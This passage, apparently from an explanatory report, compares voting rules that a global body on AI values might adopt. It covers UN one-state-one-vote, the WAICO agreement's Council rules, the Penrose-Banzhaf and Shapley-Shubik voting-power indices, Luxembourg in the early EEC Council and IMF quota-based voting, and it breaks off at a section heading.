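# Voting rules for a global body on AI values: the IMF, EU Council and square-root models

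## What a voting rule has to settle, and the starting point of one state, one vote

A voting rule turns the separate positions of a group's members into one decision. International organisations use several. The United Nations General Assembly gives every state one vote. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial difficulty, gives the most votes to the members with the largest economies. The Council of the European Union, where ministers from the 27 member governments adopt laws, usually counts both states and population. If governments jointly decided what values advanced AI systems should follow, they would have to borrow one of these rules, combine several or design a new one.

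A global AI body, meaning an organisation of governments that could decide what values AI systems follow, does not exist today. But governments have started to vote on AI at the UN, and 38 of them have signed the founding agreement of an intergovernmental AI organisation in Shanghai.

### What a global AI body would decide

An AI company trains its systems towards an alignment target, meaning the values, rules or instructions the system should follow. Companies often write the target down. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its own the Model Spec. These documents cover questions such as when a system should refuse a request, how it should handle contested political subjects, and whose instructions take priority when a user and the company want different things. At present the companies write them and can change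 them when they like.

A global AI body would take over part of that work. It would have to adopt a text and have a way to amend it later, since models keep acquiring abilities that the drafters did not foresee. It might also decide whether individual models could be released, once testers had checked them against the text.

A government that dislikes the founding text can stay out, but one that loses a vote on an amendment is already a member, and its citizens will use the AI systems that result. Deadlock over releasing a finished model costs the company money every month, but may suit a government that fears the model. So there is no strong reason to expect one voting rule to suit all of these decisions, and most international organisations keep a stricter rule for some questions.

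A hypothetical example shows the effect of how votes are counted. Five states form a body and vote on one amendment to its AI constitution, which would require AI systems to obey the law of the country where the user is, even if that law restricts political speech.

| State | Population (millions) | Share of the body's budget | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | 600 | 20% | No |
| Brell | 200 | 45% | Yes |
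| Corva | 100 | 15% | Yes |
| Dunmar | 60 | 15% | Yes |
| Estin | 40 | 5% | Abstains |

The states' positions are the same under each of these rules, but the result changes. If each state has one vote and the rule requires a majority of the votes cast, the amendment passes by three to one. It also passes if the rule requires two-thirds of the votes cast, since three out of four is 75%. It fails if the rule requires two-thirds of all members, because three out of five is only 60%. If the body weights votes by population, the yes side loses because it holds only 360 million people out of 1,000 million. If it weights votes by budget share, the yes side wins with 75%. If the body decides only by consensus, Arden's objection blocks the amendment.

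### The choices, in order

The count depends first on who is a member. If two small allies of Arden had joined the invented body before the vote, the result would have been three to three, and the amendment would have failed under every rule that needs a majority. Another membership question is whether a group of states can vote as one. Schouten, Balasubramaniam and Love (2024), in *Voting rights in treaties*, found that treaties typically give each member state one vote, and that the main exception concerns regional organisations. The World Health Organization's pandemic agreement, in a clause reproduced in the European Union's *Art. 25 Right to vote* (2025), lets such an organisation cast its member states' votes as a block. For the EU, that could mean up to 27 votes on a single instruction.

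A voting rule must also set vote weights, the number or share of votes that each member casts. Equal weights need no data, but unequal weights need a criterion, such as population or money paid in, and someone to supply the figures and keep them up to date. Weight is a poor guide to voting power, which is how often a member's vote would change the outcome. If one member holds 51% of the votes and a simple majority decides, the other members' 49% never affects the outcome.

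The threshold is the share of votes that a proposal needs to pass. A simple majority is more than half, and a supermajority is any higher threshold, commonly two-thirds or three-quarters. As the invented case shows, the total from which the share is calculated matters as much as the share itself. Two-thirds of the votes cast, two-thirds of the members in the room and two-thirds of the whole membership are separate tests, and a treaty has to specify which one applies.

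The standard analysis of how high to set the voting threshold comes from the law-and-economics scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes, and appears in Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026). A higher threshold raises decision costs, because more states must agree before the body can act. It lowers what Posner and Sykes call exploitation costs, because fewer states can be outvoted. Both costs look unusually large for AI values. A state outvoted on postal charges loses a little money, but one outvoted on the alignment target may find that the AI systems in its schools and courts work from values its public rejects. Decision costs look large because AI changes faster than the subjects of most treaties, and a body that takes four years to agree on an amendment would be regulating models that are no longer in use.

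The designers then have to decide whether one count is enough. Under a double majority, a proposal must pass two counts. In the EU Council, for example, most laws need the support of 55% of the member states, and those states must represent 65% of the EU's population. In the invented case, the amendment has a majority of the states but only 36% of the people, so requiring a majority of both would have stopped it. Adding a second count to an existing rule can only make it harder to pass a proposal, so designers who add one sometimes lower the first threshold.

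Any threshold also determines who can block. If 30 equal members vote and the bar is two-thirds, 20 yes votes carry a proposal and 11 no votes defeat it. Those 11 are a blocking minority, a group just large enough to stop a proposal. A member that can do this alone has a veto. Consensus comes close to giving every member a veto, but diplomats constantly make use of the fact that silence does not block a decision. At the World Trade Organization, as South Centre's *WTO Reform Proposals on Decision Making* (2026) sets out, a decision counts as consensual if no member present formally objects, so an absent member does not block it either. Under strict unanimity, which requires a yes from every member, Estin could defeat the amendment by abstaining.

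Members can also block a proposal before it reaches a vote. Article III of a draft treaty for an International Superintelligence Agency creates a Conference of all the parties and a smaller Executive Council. The Conference adopts and revises the treaty's annexes, but only on the Council's recommendation. Whoever can hold up a recommendation in the Council can therefore keep a proposal from the full membership, whatever the Conference's voting threshold.

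Last, a rule has to settle what stands if nothing passes. When an amendment fails, the old text usually stands. The first AI constitution would have no old text behind it, so failure would leave the companies' own documents in place, and any government content with those documents gains from a high threshold. The effect of this default is clearest in decisions on releases. Suppose three of the five invented states want to release a model, two want to stop it, and any decision takes four votes. Neither side has enough votes, so the model stays in the laboratory if it needs the body's permission, but can go on the market if companies may release whatever the body has not prohibited.

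### One state, one vote at the United Nations

The simplest way to weight votes is to count every member state's vote equally. Diplomats call this one state, one vote, and it is by far the most common arrangement. In the decades after the Second World War, about 45% of intergovernmental organisations used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting, according to a Forethought survey that is labelled a rough research note and draws partly on older scholarship. The majority and unanimity groups both gave members equal votes, so on those figures about 80% of organisations did. The survey traces the equal vote with a universal veto to traditional international law, in which no outside body could impose a decision on a sovereign state. Majority voting began in the technical unions of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, where unanimity was impractical and the stakes were low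 enough for states to accept being outvoted.

The UN General Assembly is the best-known example, with Article 18 of the UN Charter giving each of the 193 members one vote. Decisions on "important questions" need two-thirds of the members present and voting. The Charter lists these questions, which include recommendations on peace and security, elections to the UN's main councils, the admission and expulsion of members, and the budget. All other decisions need a simple majority of those present and voting, including decisions to add a new category to the two-thirds list. AI values are not on the list, so a simple majority would be enough by default, and 97 states could decide by simple majority whether to require two-thirds instead.

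Under the Assembly's rules of procedure "present and voting" covers only states that vote yes or no. Abstentions drop out of the count.

Under one state, one vote, the winning side in the UN General Assembly could represent a small share of the world's population. Adding up the members from the least populous until they have enough votes gives the minimum. On the UN Population Division's 2024 projections for 2025, which put the world at about 8.2 billion people, the 97 least populous members have some 280 million inhabitants between them. If every member votes, a simple majority could therefore in principle represent about 3.5% of humanity. The two-thirds majority required on important questions takes 129 votes, and the 129 least populous members have around 720 million inhabitants, just under 9% of the world. Defeating a proposal on an important question takes 65 votes, and the 65 least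 populous members have fewer than 80 million inhabitants, slightly under 1%. The ten most populous states, with well over half of humanity, have ten votes.

These figures are limits that real votes are unlikely to reach, because small states do not vote as a block against large ones. Tuvalu, Luxembourg and Eritrea share few positions, and a real majority of 97 almost always includes some large countries. But if a majority of states ever did represent a small minority of people on a question about AI values, nothing in Article 18 would stop the decision.

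The Assembly has already held a contested vote on AI under this rule. It adopted its first two AI resolutions, both non-binding, by consensus in 2024. The United States led the first, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence* reported that 123 countries, including China, co-sponsored it. But in February 2026 the Assembly approved a 40-member scientific panel on AI over strong American objections. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026).

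In late November, the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions and includes every member state, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by a much closer vote of 79 to 57. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), a report from a Russian state outlet, describes a text that opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and corporations, calls for wider access for developing nations and leaves out military uses. The United States and the European Union objected. The Russian news site 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) reported that Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, and that Brazil, India and China voted for it. The Russian reports give 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after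 divided vote* (2026), citing a UN press release, gives 47. The difference does not affect the result, because abstentions do not count for or against a draft.

With the same 79 votes, the draft would have failed under most other rules. The yes side had 58% of the 136 votes cast, enough for a simple majority but 12 votes short of two-thirds. A majority of the whole membership would have required 97 votes. Under consensus, any one of the 57 no votes would have blocked it. If votes had been weighted by population, the draft might well have passed, because Brazil, India and China cast only three of the 79 yes votes but have about three-eighths of the world's people. The draft still had to go to the full Assembly in December, and resolutions of this kind are non-binding recommendations.

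That last point probably explains much of why large states tolerate the rule. According to Forethought, majority voting makes it easy to get things done but hard to get powerful states to agree to it in the first place. A large state can accept defeat in a body that only makes recommendations, but nothing in the Assembly's record on AI suggests that the United States or China would accept the same rule in a body that could order changes to the models their companies build.

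### The same rule in an AI organisation

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the nearest thing to a test of one state, one vote in a body devoted to AI. China proposed it, and 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres making the usual argument for equal standing in Shanghai the next day: "Every nation needs a seat at the table". More states signed at the end of July, including Iran, Vietnam and Dominica, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign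 Representatives* (2026). Dominica, with about 66,000 inhabitants, has one vote, as does China, with more than 20,000 times as many.

Each member has one vote in the Council, the organisation's decision-making organ. Under Article 7, two-thirds of the members must be present for a quorum. The Council decides by consensus or, if consensus proves impossible "after every effort has been exhausted", by two-thirds of the members present and voting. Two readings of the agreement describe these rules the same way. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean, goes through it article by article. *Интеллектуальное большинство* ("The Intellectual Majority"), Anna Sytnik's column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, uses the text that Russia's foreign ministry published.

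The fallback to a vote weakens a single state's objection. In the invented five-state body, Arden could block the amendment under pure consensus, but under WAICO's rule it could only force a vote, which it would lose by three to one.

Article 7 also allows a fairly small share of members to carry a decision. With 29 members the quorum is 20, and two-thirds of 20 voters is 14, slightly less than half the membership. Magliveras gives the figure as 13, but 13 out of 20 is 65%, which is less than two-thirds. With all 38 current signatories as members, the quorum would be 26 and 18 votes could carry a decision. If all 38 voted, a proposal would need 26 votes and 13 states could block it.

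The agreement enters into force after only three ratifications, so the quorum would at first be two states. Magliveras warns that one vote could then be enough to take a decision. That is true only if the other state abstains and the Council, like the General Assembly, leaves abstentions out of the count. If both states vote, both must agree. In either case, two governments could take decisions in the name of a world organisation until more members joined.

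That stage may not be far off. China was the first to ratify, in early November 2026, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). Russia's government had accepted the agreement by 18 November, according to *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (Казаков, 2026). *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, from the Russian business site Klerk.ru, says the agreement takes effect on 26 November. It may have confused two dates, since it gives the same date for the Russian government's decree, and the Chinese and Russian announcements don't mention a third ratification.

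WAICO is far from the global AI body described above. Magliveras lists its functions as matching supply and demand for AI among members, building members' capacity, aligning strategies, governance rules and technical standards, encouraging open-source development, and cooperating with the UN and other organisations. It covers only civilian AI. None of these functions lets the Council write an alignment target for a company's models or forbid a release, and members must settle disputes by consultation, without compulsory arbitration. Magliveras thinks the organisation could in time produce binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty, which would make the two-thirds fallback matter much more. *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*, an opinion column in The Business Times, argues that the organisation does not need authority to shape how the world uses AI. That is plausible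 for technical standards, which spread through products, but harder to believe for values, because the companies that train the leading models would have to choose to comply.

Most of those companies are American, but neither the United States nor any other G7 or EU country is a member. The Council can therefore make a valid two-thirds decision that applies to none of the governments with legal power over OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

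Members have equal votes but unequal positions in the organisation. Sytnik points out that the headquarters is in Shanghai and that the Chinese government is the agreement's depositary, the office that keeps the treaty and receives ratifications. The organisation has no standing independent scientific panel, although it plans to work on technical standards. With the Council's approval, it can accept money from governments, companies and individuals, and the agreement does not cap any one donor's share or require a public register of receipts. Members' regular contributions follow a scale of classes borrowed from the Universal Postal Union and do not affect their votes. A state that pays for much of the work, hosts the staff and supplies many of the models has many ways to influence what reaches the Council's agenda, of which its single vote may be the least important.

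## Working out who really has power under a rule

When every state has one vote, as in the General Assembly or WAICO's Council, any two members could swap places without changing a result, so all members have equal voting power. When weights differ, a member with almost half the votes can have no more power than a member with a single vote, and a member with a vote can have no power at all. Anyone who sets weights for a global AI body therefore needs a way to work out how much power those weights give each member.

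### Why 49 votes can be worth no more than one

Suppose a body has three members. A holds 50 votes, B holds 49 and C holds 1, and a proposal needs 51 votes to pass. Only three combinations of yes votes can pass it. Voting theorists call these winning coalitions, and call a member decisive in a coalition if the proposal would fail without that member's vote.

| Members voting yes | Votes | Decisive members |
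|---|---|---|
| A and B | 99 | A and B |
| A and C | 51 | A and C |
| A, B and C | 100 | A |

A is decisive three times, B once and C once. B and C have only 50 votes between them, so nothing passes without A, and A needs only one of them to pass a proposal. B's 49 votes therefore give it no more power than C's single vote.

A member's power depends on the threshold as well as the weights. If a proposal needed 52 votes, A and C would fall one short, so only A and B, or all three together, could pass it. B would then have as much power as A, since either could block any proposal, and C would have none. *Voting Power* (Napel, 2017) gives an example in which no member is as close to half the votes. With 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes and a simple majority, any two members can pass a proposal, so all three have equal power.

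### The Penrose-Banzhaf index

Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and mathematician, turned this kind of count into a measure in 1946. Mainstream scholars overlooked it, and the American jurist John Banzhaf arrived at much the same idea in 1965, as Felsenthal and Machover recount in *A Priori Voting Power* (2003). To calculate the index for one member, list every coalition that includes it, winning or losing. With n members there are 2^(n−1) of these. Then count the coalitions that win with the member and lose without it, and divide:

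Penrose-Banzhaf index = number of coalitions in which the member is decisive ÷ 2^(n−1)

In the three-member body, each member belongs to four coalitions, so A scores 3/4 and B and C score 1/4 each. A member's index is also the probability that its vote would settle the result if all the other members tossed coins to decide theirs.

A member's chance of ending up on the winning side is one half plus half its index. A gets its way in 87.5% of all possible votes, and B and C each do in 62.5%. A member with no power still gets its way half of the time by luck, so a government's record of being on the winning side is a poor measure of its influence unless one subtracts the luck.

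Analysts often rescale the scores to add up to 100%, which here gives 60%, 20% and 20%. The rescaled figures allow comparisons between members under one rule, but Felsenthal and Machover warn against using them to compare rules. For example, three equal members each have a rescaled score of one third under both a simple majority and unanimity. But their unscaled scores fall from 1/2 to 1/4 when the body moves from a simple majority to unanimity, so each member loses half of its power.

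### The Shapley-Shubik index

The game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a different measure in 1954. They imagined members joining the yes side one at a time until their votes reach the threshold. The member whose votes reach it is pivotal, and a member's index is the share of all possible orders in which that member is pivotal. Three members can join in six orders. B is pivotal only when it joins second, after A, and the same is true of C. A is pivotal in the other four orders, so A scores 67% and B and C score 17% each.

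The same figures come from the list of coalitions. For each coalition in which the member is decisive, add

(s − 1)! × (n − s)! ÷ n!

where s is the number of members in the coalition and the exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every whole number below it, so that 3! is 6 (0! counts as 1). A's two coalitions of two members add 1/6 each, and the full coalition adds 2/6, which again makes 4/6.

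The two indices started from different ideas of power. Shapley and Shubik assumed that the winning side shares out a fixed prize, and their index estimates each member's share. Penrose was interested in whether the proposal passes. The sociologist James Coleman argued in 1971 that Penrose's question usually fits better, because a vote ordinarily commits the whole group to an action and the winners cannot divide the consequences among themselves. This applies to a clause in an AI constitution, since AI systems would also follow it in the countries that voted no. Felsenthal and Machover agree with Coleman and doubt whether the prize idea makes mathematical sense.

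Napel is more tolerant of the Shapley-Shubik index. He reasons that if the most enthusiastic members join a coalition first, the pivotal member is the least enthusiastic one whose vote the others still need, and it can demand changes to the wording in return. On that reading, the Shapley-Shubik index suits the negotiations in which governments write a text, and the Penrose-Banzhaf index suits the yes-or-no vote on the finished text, both of which a global AI body would hold.

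The choice between the Penrose-Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices often makes little difference. Napel calculates that in a body whose five members have 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes, with a threshold of 51, the largest member has 44% of the power on the rescaled Penrose-Banzhaf index and 45% on the Shapley-Shubik index. Under any rule with one set of weights and one threshold, the two indices never rank members in opposite orders.

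The Penrose-Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices can give very different results when some members have vetoes. The UN Security Council needs nine yes votes out of 15 and the consent of all five permanent members. Napel notes that, leaving abstentions aside, this rule is equivalent to giving each permanent member 7 votes and each elected member 1, with a threshold of 39. On those weights, a permanent member has about 10 times the power of an elected member by the Penrose-Banzhaf index and about 105 times by the Shapley-Shubik index. The gap is so large because the Shapley-Shubik index has members join in random order and credits the one who completes a winning coalition. That is usually the last permanent member, who tends to join after enough elected members already have. If a global AI body copied the Security Council's vetoes, its critics and defenders could therefore quote correctly calculated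 power ratios that differ tenfold.

When a rule requires two separate counts, the Penrose-Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices can even rank the same two members in opposite orders. In an example that Napel takes from earlier work, a proposal needs two votes from a group of four members with one vote each, and three of the five votes in a second group, where one member has two votes and three have one. On the Penrose-Banzhaf index, a member of the first group scores 18.8% and a one-vote member of the second group scores 17.2%. On the Shapley-Shubik index, they score 9.3% and 10.5%.

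### Luxembourg in the 1958 Council

The best-known case of a member with a vote and no power is Luxembourg in the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the EU. From 1958 to 1972, France, Germany and Italy each had four votes in the Council of Ministers, Belgium and the Netherlands each had two, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal from the European Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass.

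| Member | Votes | Share of votes | Coalitions in which decisive (of 32) | Penrose-Banzhaf index | Shapley-Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy (each) | 4 | 23.5% | 10 | 31.3% | 23.3% |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2 | 11.8% | 6 | 18.8% | 15.0% |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 5.9% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Luxembourg had zero voting power because all the other members' weights were even numbers. Its vote could have changed a result only if the others had supplied exactly 11 votes, and fours and twos never add up to 11. If they supplied 12, the proposal passed without Luxembourg, and if they supplied 10, Luxembourg's vote brought the total only to 11 and the proposal failed.

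Luxembourg's index was zero only for decisions where the treaty required a Commission proposal. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) points out that other decisions needed both 12 votes and the approval of at least four of the six members. If France, Germany and Italy were in favour and Belgium and the Netherlands against, the three large members had 12 votes but still needed Luxembourg as the fourth state. This is the only case in which Luxembourg's vote was decisive, so the four-state requirement gave the smallest member an index of 1/32.

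Luxembourg also had close partners in Belgium and the Netherlands. If the three agreed to cast their five votes together, following whatever a majority of them preferred, the Council would in effect have four members with 5, 4, 4 and 4 votes, and any three of them could pass a proposal. Luxembourg's Penrose-Banzhaf index would rise from 0 to 18.8%, Belgium and the Netherlands would stay at 18.8%, and the three large members would rise to 37.5%. The Shapley-Shubik index gives a different result here too, with Belgium and the Netherlands falling from 15% to 10%. Adding up the members' separate scores does not give these figures, so designers of any body that lets a regional organisation vote for its member states have to repeat the whole calculation with the bloc as one member.

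When Denmark, Ireland and the United Kingdom joined in 1973, Luxembourg's weight rose to two votes and the large members' weights rose to ten, according to CVCE's table of the weights since 1958, *Evolution of the vote by qualified majority within the Council*. Luxembourg's share of the votes fell from 5.9% to 3.4%, but its voting power rose. Felsenthal and Machover attribute this mostly to blunders in allocating the weights. They calculate that by 1981 Luxembourg, with two votes, had exactly the same power as Denmark and Ireland, with three each. The governments had negotiated over the weights but seem not to have checked how much power each member would get.

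### The power to pass and the power to block

A member's vote can be decisive by carrying a proposal or by stopping one, and Coleman measured these separately. A member's power to block is the share of passing votes in which the proposal would have failed had that member changed sides. Its power to pass is the share of failed votes in which the proposal would have passed had that member changed sides. The Penrose-Banzhaf index is the harmonic mean of the two.

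The invented body from the previous section illustrates the threshold's effect. Its five states have one vote each, so if none abstains, they can divide in 32 ways.

| Yes votes needed | Divisions in which a proposal passes | Each state's power to block | Each state's power to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 16 (50%) | 38% | 38% |
| 4 of 5 | 6 (19%) | 67% | 15% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 (3%) | 100% | 3% |

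Raising the threshold from three votes to four almost doubles each state's power to block proposals and cuts its power to pass them by more than half. At unanimity every state can block any proposal, but a state can rarely rescue a failing one by changing its vote, because it would have to be the only state opposed. The Penrose-Banzhaf index falls from 38% at three votes to 25% at four and 6% at unanimity, so each state's overall influence over results shrinks even as its power to block grows.

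When weights are unequal, a higher threshold also changes members' relative power. If the same body weights votes by budget share and a simple majority decides, Arden's 20% gives it no more power than Corva's 15%. At two-thirds, Arden has more power than Corva, and Arden's power to block rises from 20% to 56%. Brell, which pays 45% of the budget, gains a full veto at that threshold, but its power to pass drops from 76% to 39%. One proposal for an international AGI project gives the United States 52% of the votes. A state with that share would have all the power under a simple majority. At two-thirds it would keep its veto but need partners to pass anything.

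Machover (2007), in *Penrose's square-root rule and the EU Council of Ministers*, observes that governments care considerably more about their power to block proposals than their power to pass them, even if most officials cannot calculate either. He adds that when voting weights increase with population, raising the threshold is the only way to give each government more power to block. For an EU of 27 members, he reports that the chance of a randomly chosen proposal passing falls quickly as the threshold rises above 51% and becomes "dangerously small" at about 73%.

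Whether a government should want the power to block or the power to pass depends on what happens when a vote fails. A government that fears a new model needs the power to block if releases require permission, but the power to pass a prohibition if releases go ahead by default. A delegation that bargains for a veto out of habit could end up with the wrong power.

### The dispute over random votes

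All of these percentages assume that each member votes as if tossing a fair coin, independently of the others, because the Penrose-Banzhaf index counts every coalition as equally likely. Real governments vote very differently. If all 193 members of the General Assembly tossed coins, a proposal would reach two-thirds only about twice in a million votes, yet only two states opposed the Assembly's AI panel.

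In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) used elections to test the assumption that votes behave like coin tosses. The more coins one tosses, the closer the result tends to be to an even split. If the assumption held, the margin of victory, as a share of the vote, should therefore shrink with the square root of the number of voters, so that a state with 100 times as many voters has margins one-tenth as wide. In a formula where the margin is proportional to the number of voters raised to some power, that power should be −0.5. If size made no difference, it would be 0.

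They fitted the formula to every state's result in the US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000 and got −0.16, which means a state with 100 times as many voters has margins about half as wide. They repeated the analysis for both chambers of US state legislatures, the US House of Representatives from 1896 to 1992, the US Senate, and national elections in Europe from 1950 to 1998, leaving out races in which the loser got under 10% of the vote. All the results were closer to 0 than to −0.5.

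Their explanation is that voters move together, because events such as a recession or a scandal shift opinion across a whole region or country. A simulation supports this. They took presidential votes by congressional district, removed each year's national swing, and shuffled the districts at random into artificial states, which also removed the regional swings. The fitted exponent was −0.494, almost exactly the −0.5 expected if voters tossed coins.

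The finding most weakens arguments about individual citizens. Estimating how often a citizen of a large country decides that country's vote requires an assumption about how close its elections are, and the square-root rule for states' weights assumes that citizens vote as if by independent coin tosses. The evidence from Gelman and colleagues suggests that weights proportional to population come closer to treating citizens equally. Their data do not test how governments vote in a council once the weights are set, but national governments' positions are also correlated, so there is little reason to expect them to vote independently either.

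Defenders of the indices reply that the measures were never meant to predict votes. Felsenthal and Machover compare equal voting power to equality before the law, which gives people the same standing but not the same success. What a government achieves also depends on its diplomacy, alliances and interest in the issue, which can all change while the voting rule stays in the treaty. On this view, drafters who do not know what future votes will be about should ignore these factors. Dennis Leech, an economist who calculated voting power at the IMF, argues that analysts should count every possible outcome because every voter has the right to choose either way. Leech, Felsenthal and Machover make their case in *In Defence of Voting Power Analysis*, a set of replies to another critic, Max Albert.

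Gelman and colleagues accept that a constitution should ignore passing political patterns, and they would not give Utah extra electoral votes because its elections are lopsided. But they argue that treating all voters alike does not require treating all combinations of votes as equally likely. A model can give every voter the same role and still let neighbours vote similarly, and a pattern that appears in every electoral system they examined is hardly temporary. They seem to have the stronger argument, at least when the indices are used to work out how many votes a country deserves.

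An experiment offers the defenders some support. In *Standard Voting Power Indices Work*, researchers gave people in supervised online chat rooms blocks of votes and let them trade support. Two standard indices matched the power that participants turned out to have, while vote shares did not. But the experiment deliberately excluded most other political forces. It shows that the indices can measure power under a rule in isolation, as their defenders claim, but it is little guide to power in a meeting of governments with allies and trade deals.

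Some results need no assumptions about probabilities. Luxembourg was powerless in votes on Commission proposals however the other members voted, because no combination of their votes came to 11. It is equally certain that a 50-vote member has a veto when the threshold is 51. The exact percentages are much less certain because they do depend on such assumptions, as does the equality between B and C in the three-member body. If C were A's closest ally and B were A's rival, C's single vote would regularly help A pass proposals, while B's 49 votes would make no difference. The indices are a reasonable way to identify members with no power or with a veto, and to compare two drafts of a rule, but there is reason to be sceptical when a negotiator claims that a country's influence would be 8.4%.

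*More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices* argues that power-index studies of the EU cannot take account of its institutional structure, and that their conclusions depend heavily on how the analyst divides up the possible outcomes. The two main indices illustrate the second objection, since one treats every coalition as equally likely and the other treats every size of coalition as equally likely.

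The first complaint can be partly answered. Where one body can act only on another's recommendation, as under the draft superintelligence treaty, an analyst can treat the two bodies' voting rules as a single rule that requires a winning coalition in both, and recalculate the index. The index still doesn't account for who drafts the recommendation or how long the recommending body may delay it.

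## Weighting votes by money: the IMF and the World Bank

The United States has 831,394 votes at the International Monetary Fund, and Tuvalu has 1,477. The IMF's 191 member governments pay into a common pool, which the IMF lends to members that run short of foreign currency. A member's subscription to the pool, called its quota, determines most of its votes. The rationale is that governments that contribute more of the money should have more control over the loans.

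The World Bank, which came out of the same 1944 Bretton Woods conference, weights votes in a similar way. A global AI body would not lend money, so its designers would have to choose a substitute for the quota. The obvious candidates are the size of a member's economy and its computing capacity for training and running AI systems.

### From an economy to a vote total

Governments negotiate quotas with the help of a formula that they agreed in 2008 and that, according to the IMF, is still in use. It starts from a country's share of the world total on four variables, with the weights that the IMF gives here:

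| Variable | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 50% | The size of the economy, 60% at market exchange rates and 40% at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries |
| Openness | 30% | Yearly payments to and receipts from other countries |
| Variability | 15% | How much those receipts and net capital flows fluctuate |
| Reserves | 5% | Holdings of foreign currency and gold |

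GDP and reserves mostly reflect a country's ability to pay, while openness and variability reflect how likely it is to need a loan. The formula adds up the four weighted shares and then compresses the result:

calculated quota share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Raising the weighted total to the power of 0.95 narrows the gap between large and small members. If one country's total is 1,000 times another's, its share is about 708 times as large. The IMF then rescales the shares so that they add up to 100%.

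Calculated quotas are only a guide, because governments have to agree any change to actual quotas. An increase they agreed in 2023 was still waiting for the US Congress in October 2026, according to IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'* (2026). Actual quota shares therefore differ a good deal from calculated ones, and neither follows population. Luxembourg has more votes than Bangladesh, and Ireland has more than Nigeria.

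Article XII of the IMF's treaty, the Articles of Agreement, gives each member one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (SDRs) of quota, according to the amended text in the Irish Statute Book. The SDR is the IMF's unit of account and was worth about $1.42 in 2016, so each vote corresponded to about $142,000 of quota. Members also share equally a pool of basic votes that makes up 5.502% of all votes. The full list of votes in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2025) implies that each member has 1,452 basic votes.

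| Member | Quota (SDR million) | Votes from quota | Basic votes | Total | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 82,994.2 | 829,942 | 1,452 | 831,394 | 16.49% |
| China | 30,482.9 | 304,829 | 1,452 | 306,281 | 6.08% |
| Tuvalu | 2.5 | 25 | 1,452 | 1,477 | 0.03% |

The American quota is about 33,000 times Tuvalu's, but the United States has only 563 times as many votes. Basic votes account for 98% of Tuvalu's total. They reduce the United States' share of the votes to nearly one percentage point below its 17.4% share of the quotas.

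The drafters at Bretton Woods added basic votes so that the IMF would not look too much like a business corporation. Each member got a flat 250, which stayed fixed while quotas grew. *Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund* (Leech 2002) shows that members' combined basic votes fell from over 14% of the total in 1956 to 2.1% in 1999, even though many small countries joined. The amended article prevents this by setting basic votes as a percentage of the total instead of a fixed number. A global AI body that wanted to protect small members would need to do the same, particularly if its other votes were tied to something that grows as fast as computing capacity.

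### What each threshold controls

The IMF uses three voting thresholds. Loans, policy decisions and many other matters need a simple majority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund*. A table in a 2016 IMF report lists the financial decisions that need a larger majority.

| Threshold | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Simple majority of votes cast | Loans and most policy decisions |
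| 70% of all votes | Interest rates on loans and on SDRs, postponing a repayment, suspending a member's voting rights |
| 85% of all votes | Changing quotas, selling gold, creating new SDRs, expelling a member, amending the treaty |

The 70% and 85% thresholds are shares of all the votes in the organisation, so abstaining has the same effect as voting no.

When a proposal needs 85% of the votes, a group with more than 15% can block it. The United States has 16.49%, so the other 190 members, with 83.51%, cannot pass such a proposal without it. They can pass one that needs 70%. To block a proposal at that threshold, the United States would need partners with about another 13.5%, such as Japan, Germany and France. No other member can block a proposal alone at either threshold.

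The American veto is deliberate. The IMF's original Articles, reproduced on govinfo, required four-fifths of the votes to change quotas, and the United States then had about 33%. According to Leech, governments raised the threshold to 85% in 1969 so that the United States could reduce its contribution without losing its veto. If the threshold had stayed at 80%, the American share would now be too small to block quota changes.

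Other countries can block decisions that need 85% of the votes if they act together. The 27 EU members together hold 25.5%, more than the United States. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa hold 14.15%, just too little, but Indonesia's votes would take them past 15%. An amendment to the treaty also needs the support of three-fifths of the members, or 115 countries. The 77 members with the fewest votes could therefore block an amendment, but not pass one, even though together they hold less than 4% of the votes.

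### Directors who vote for groups

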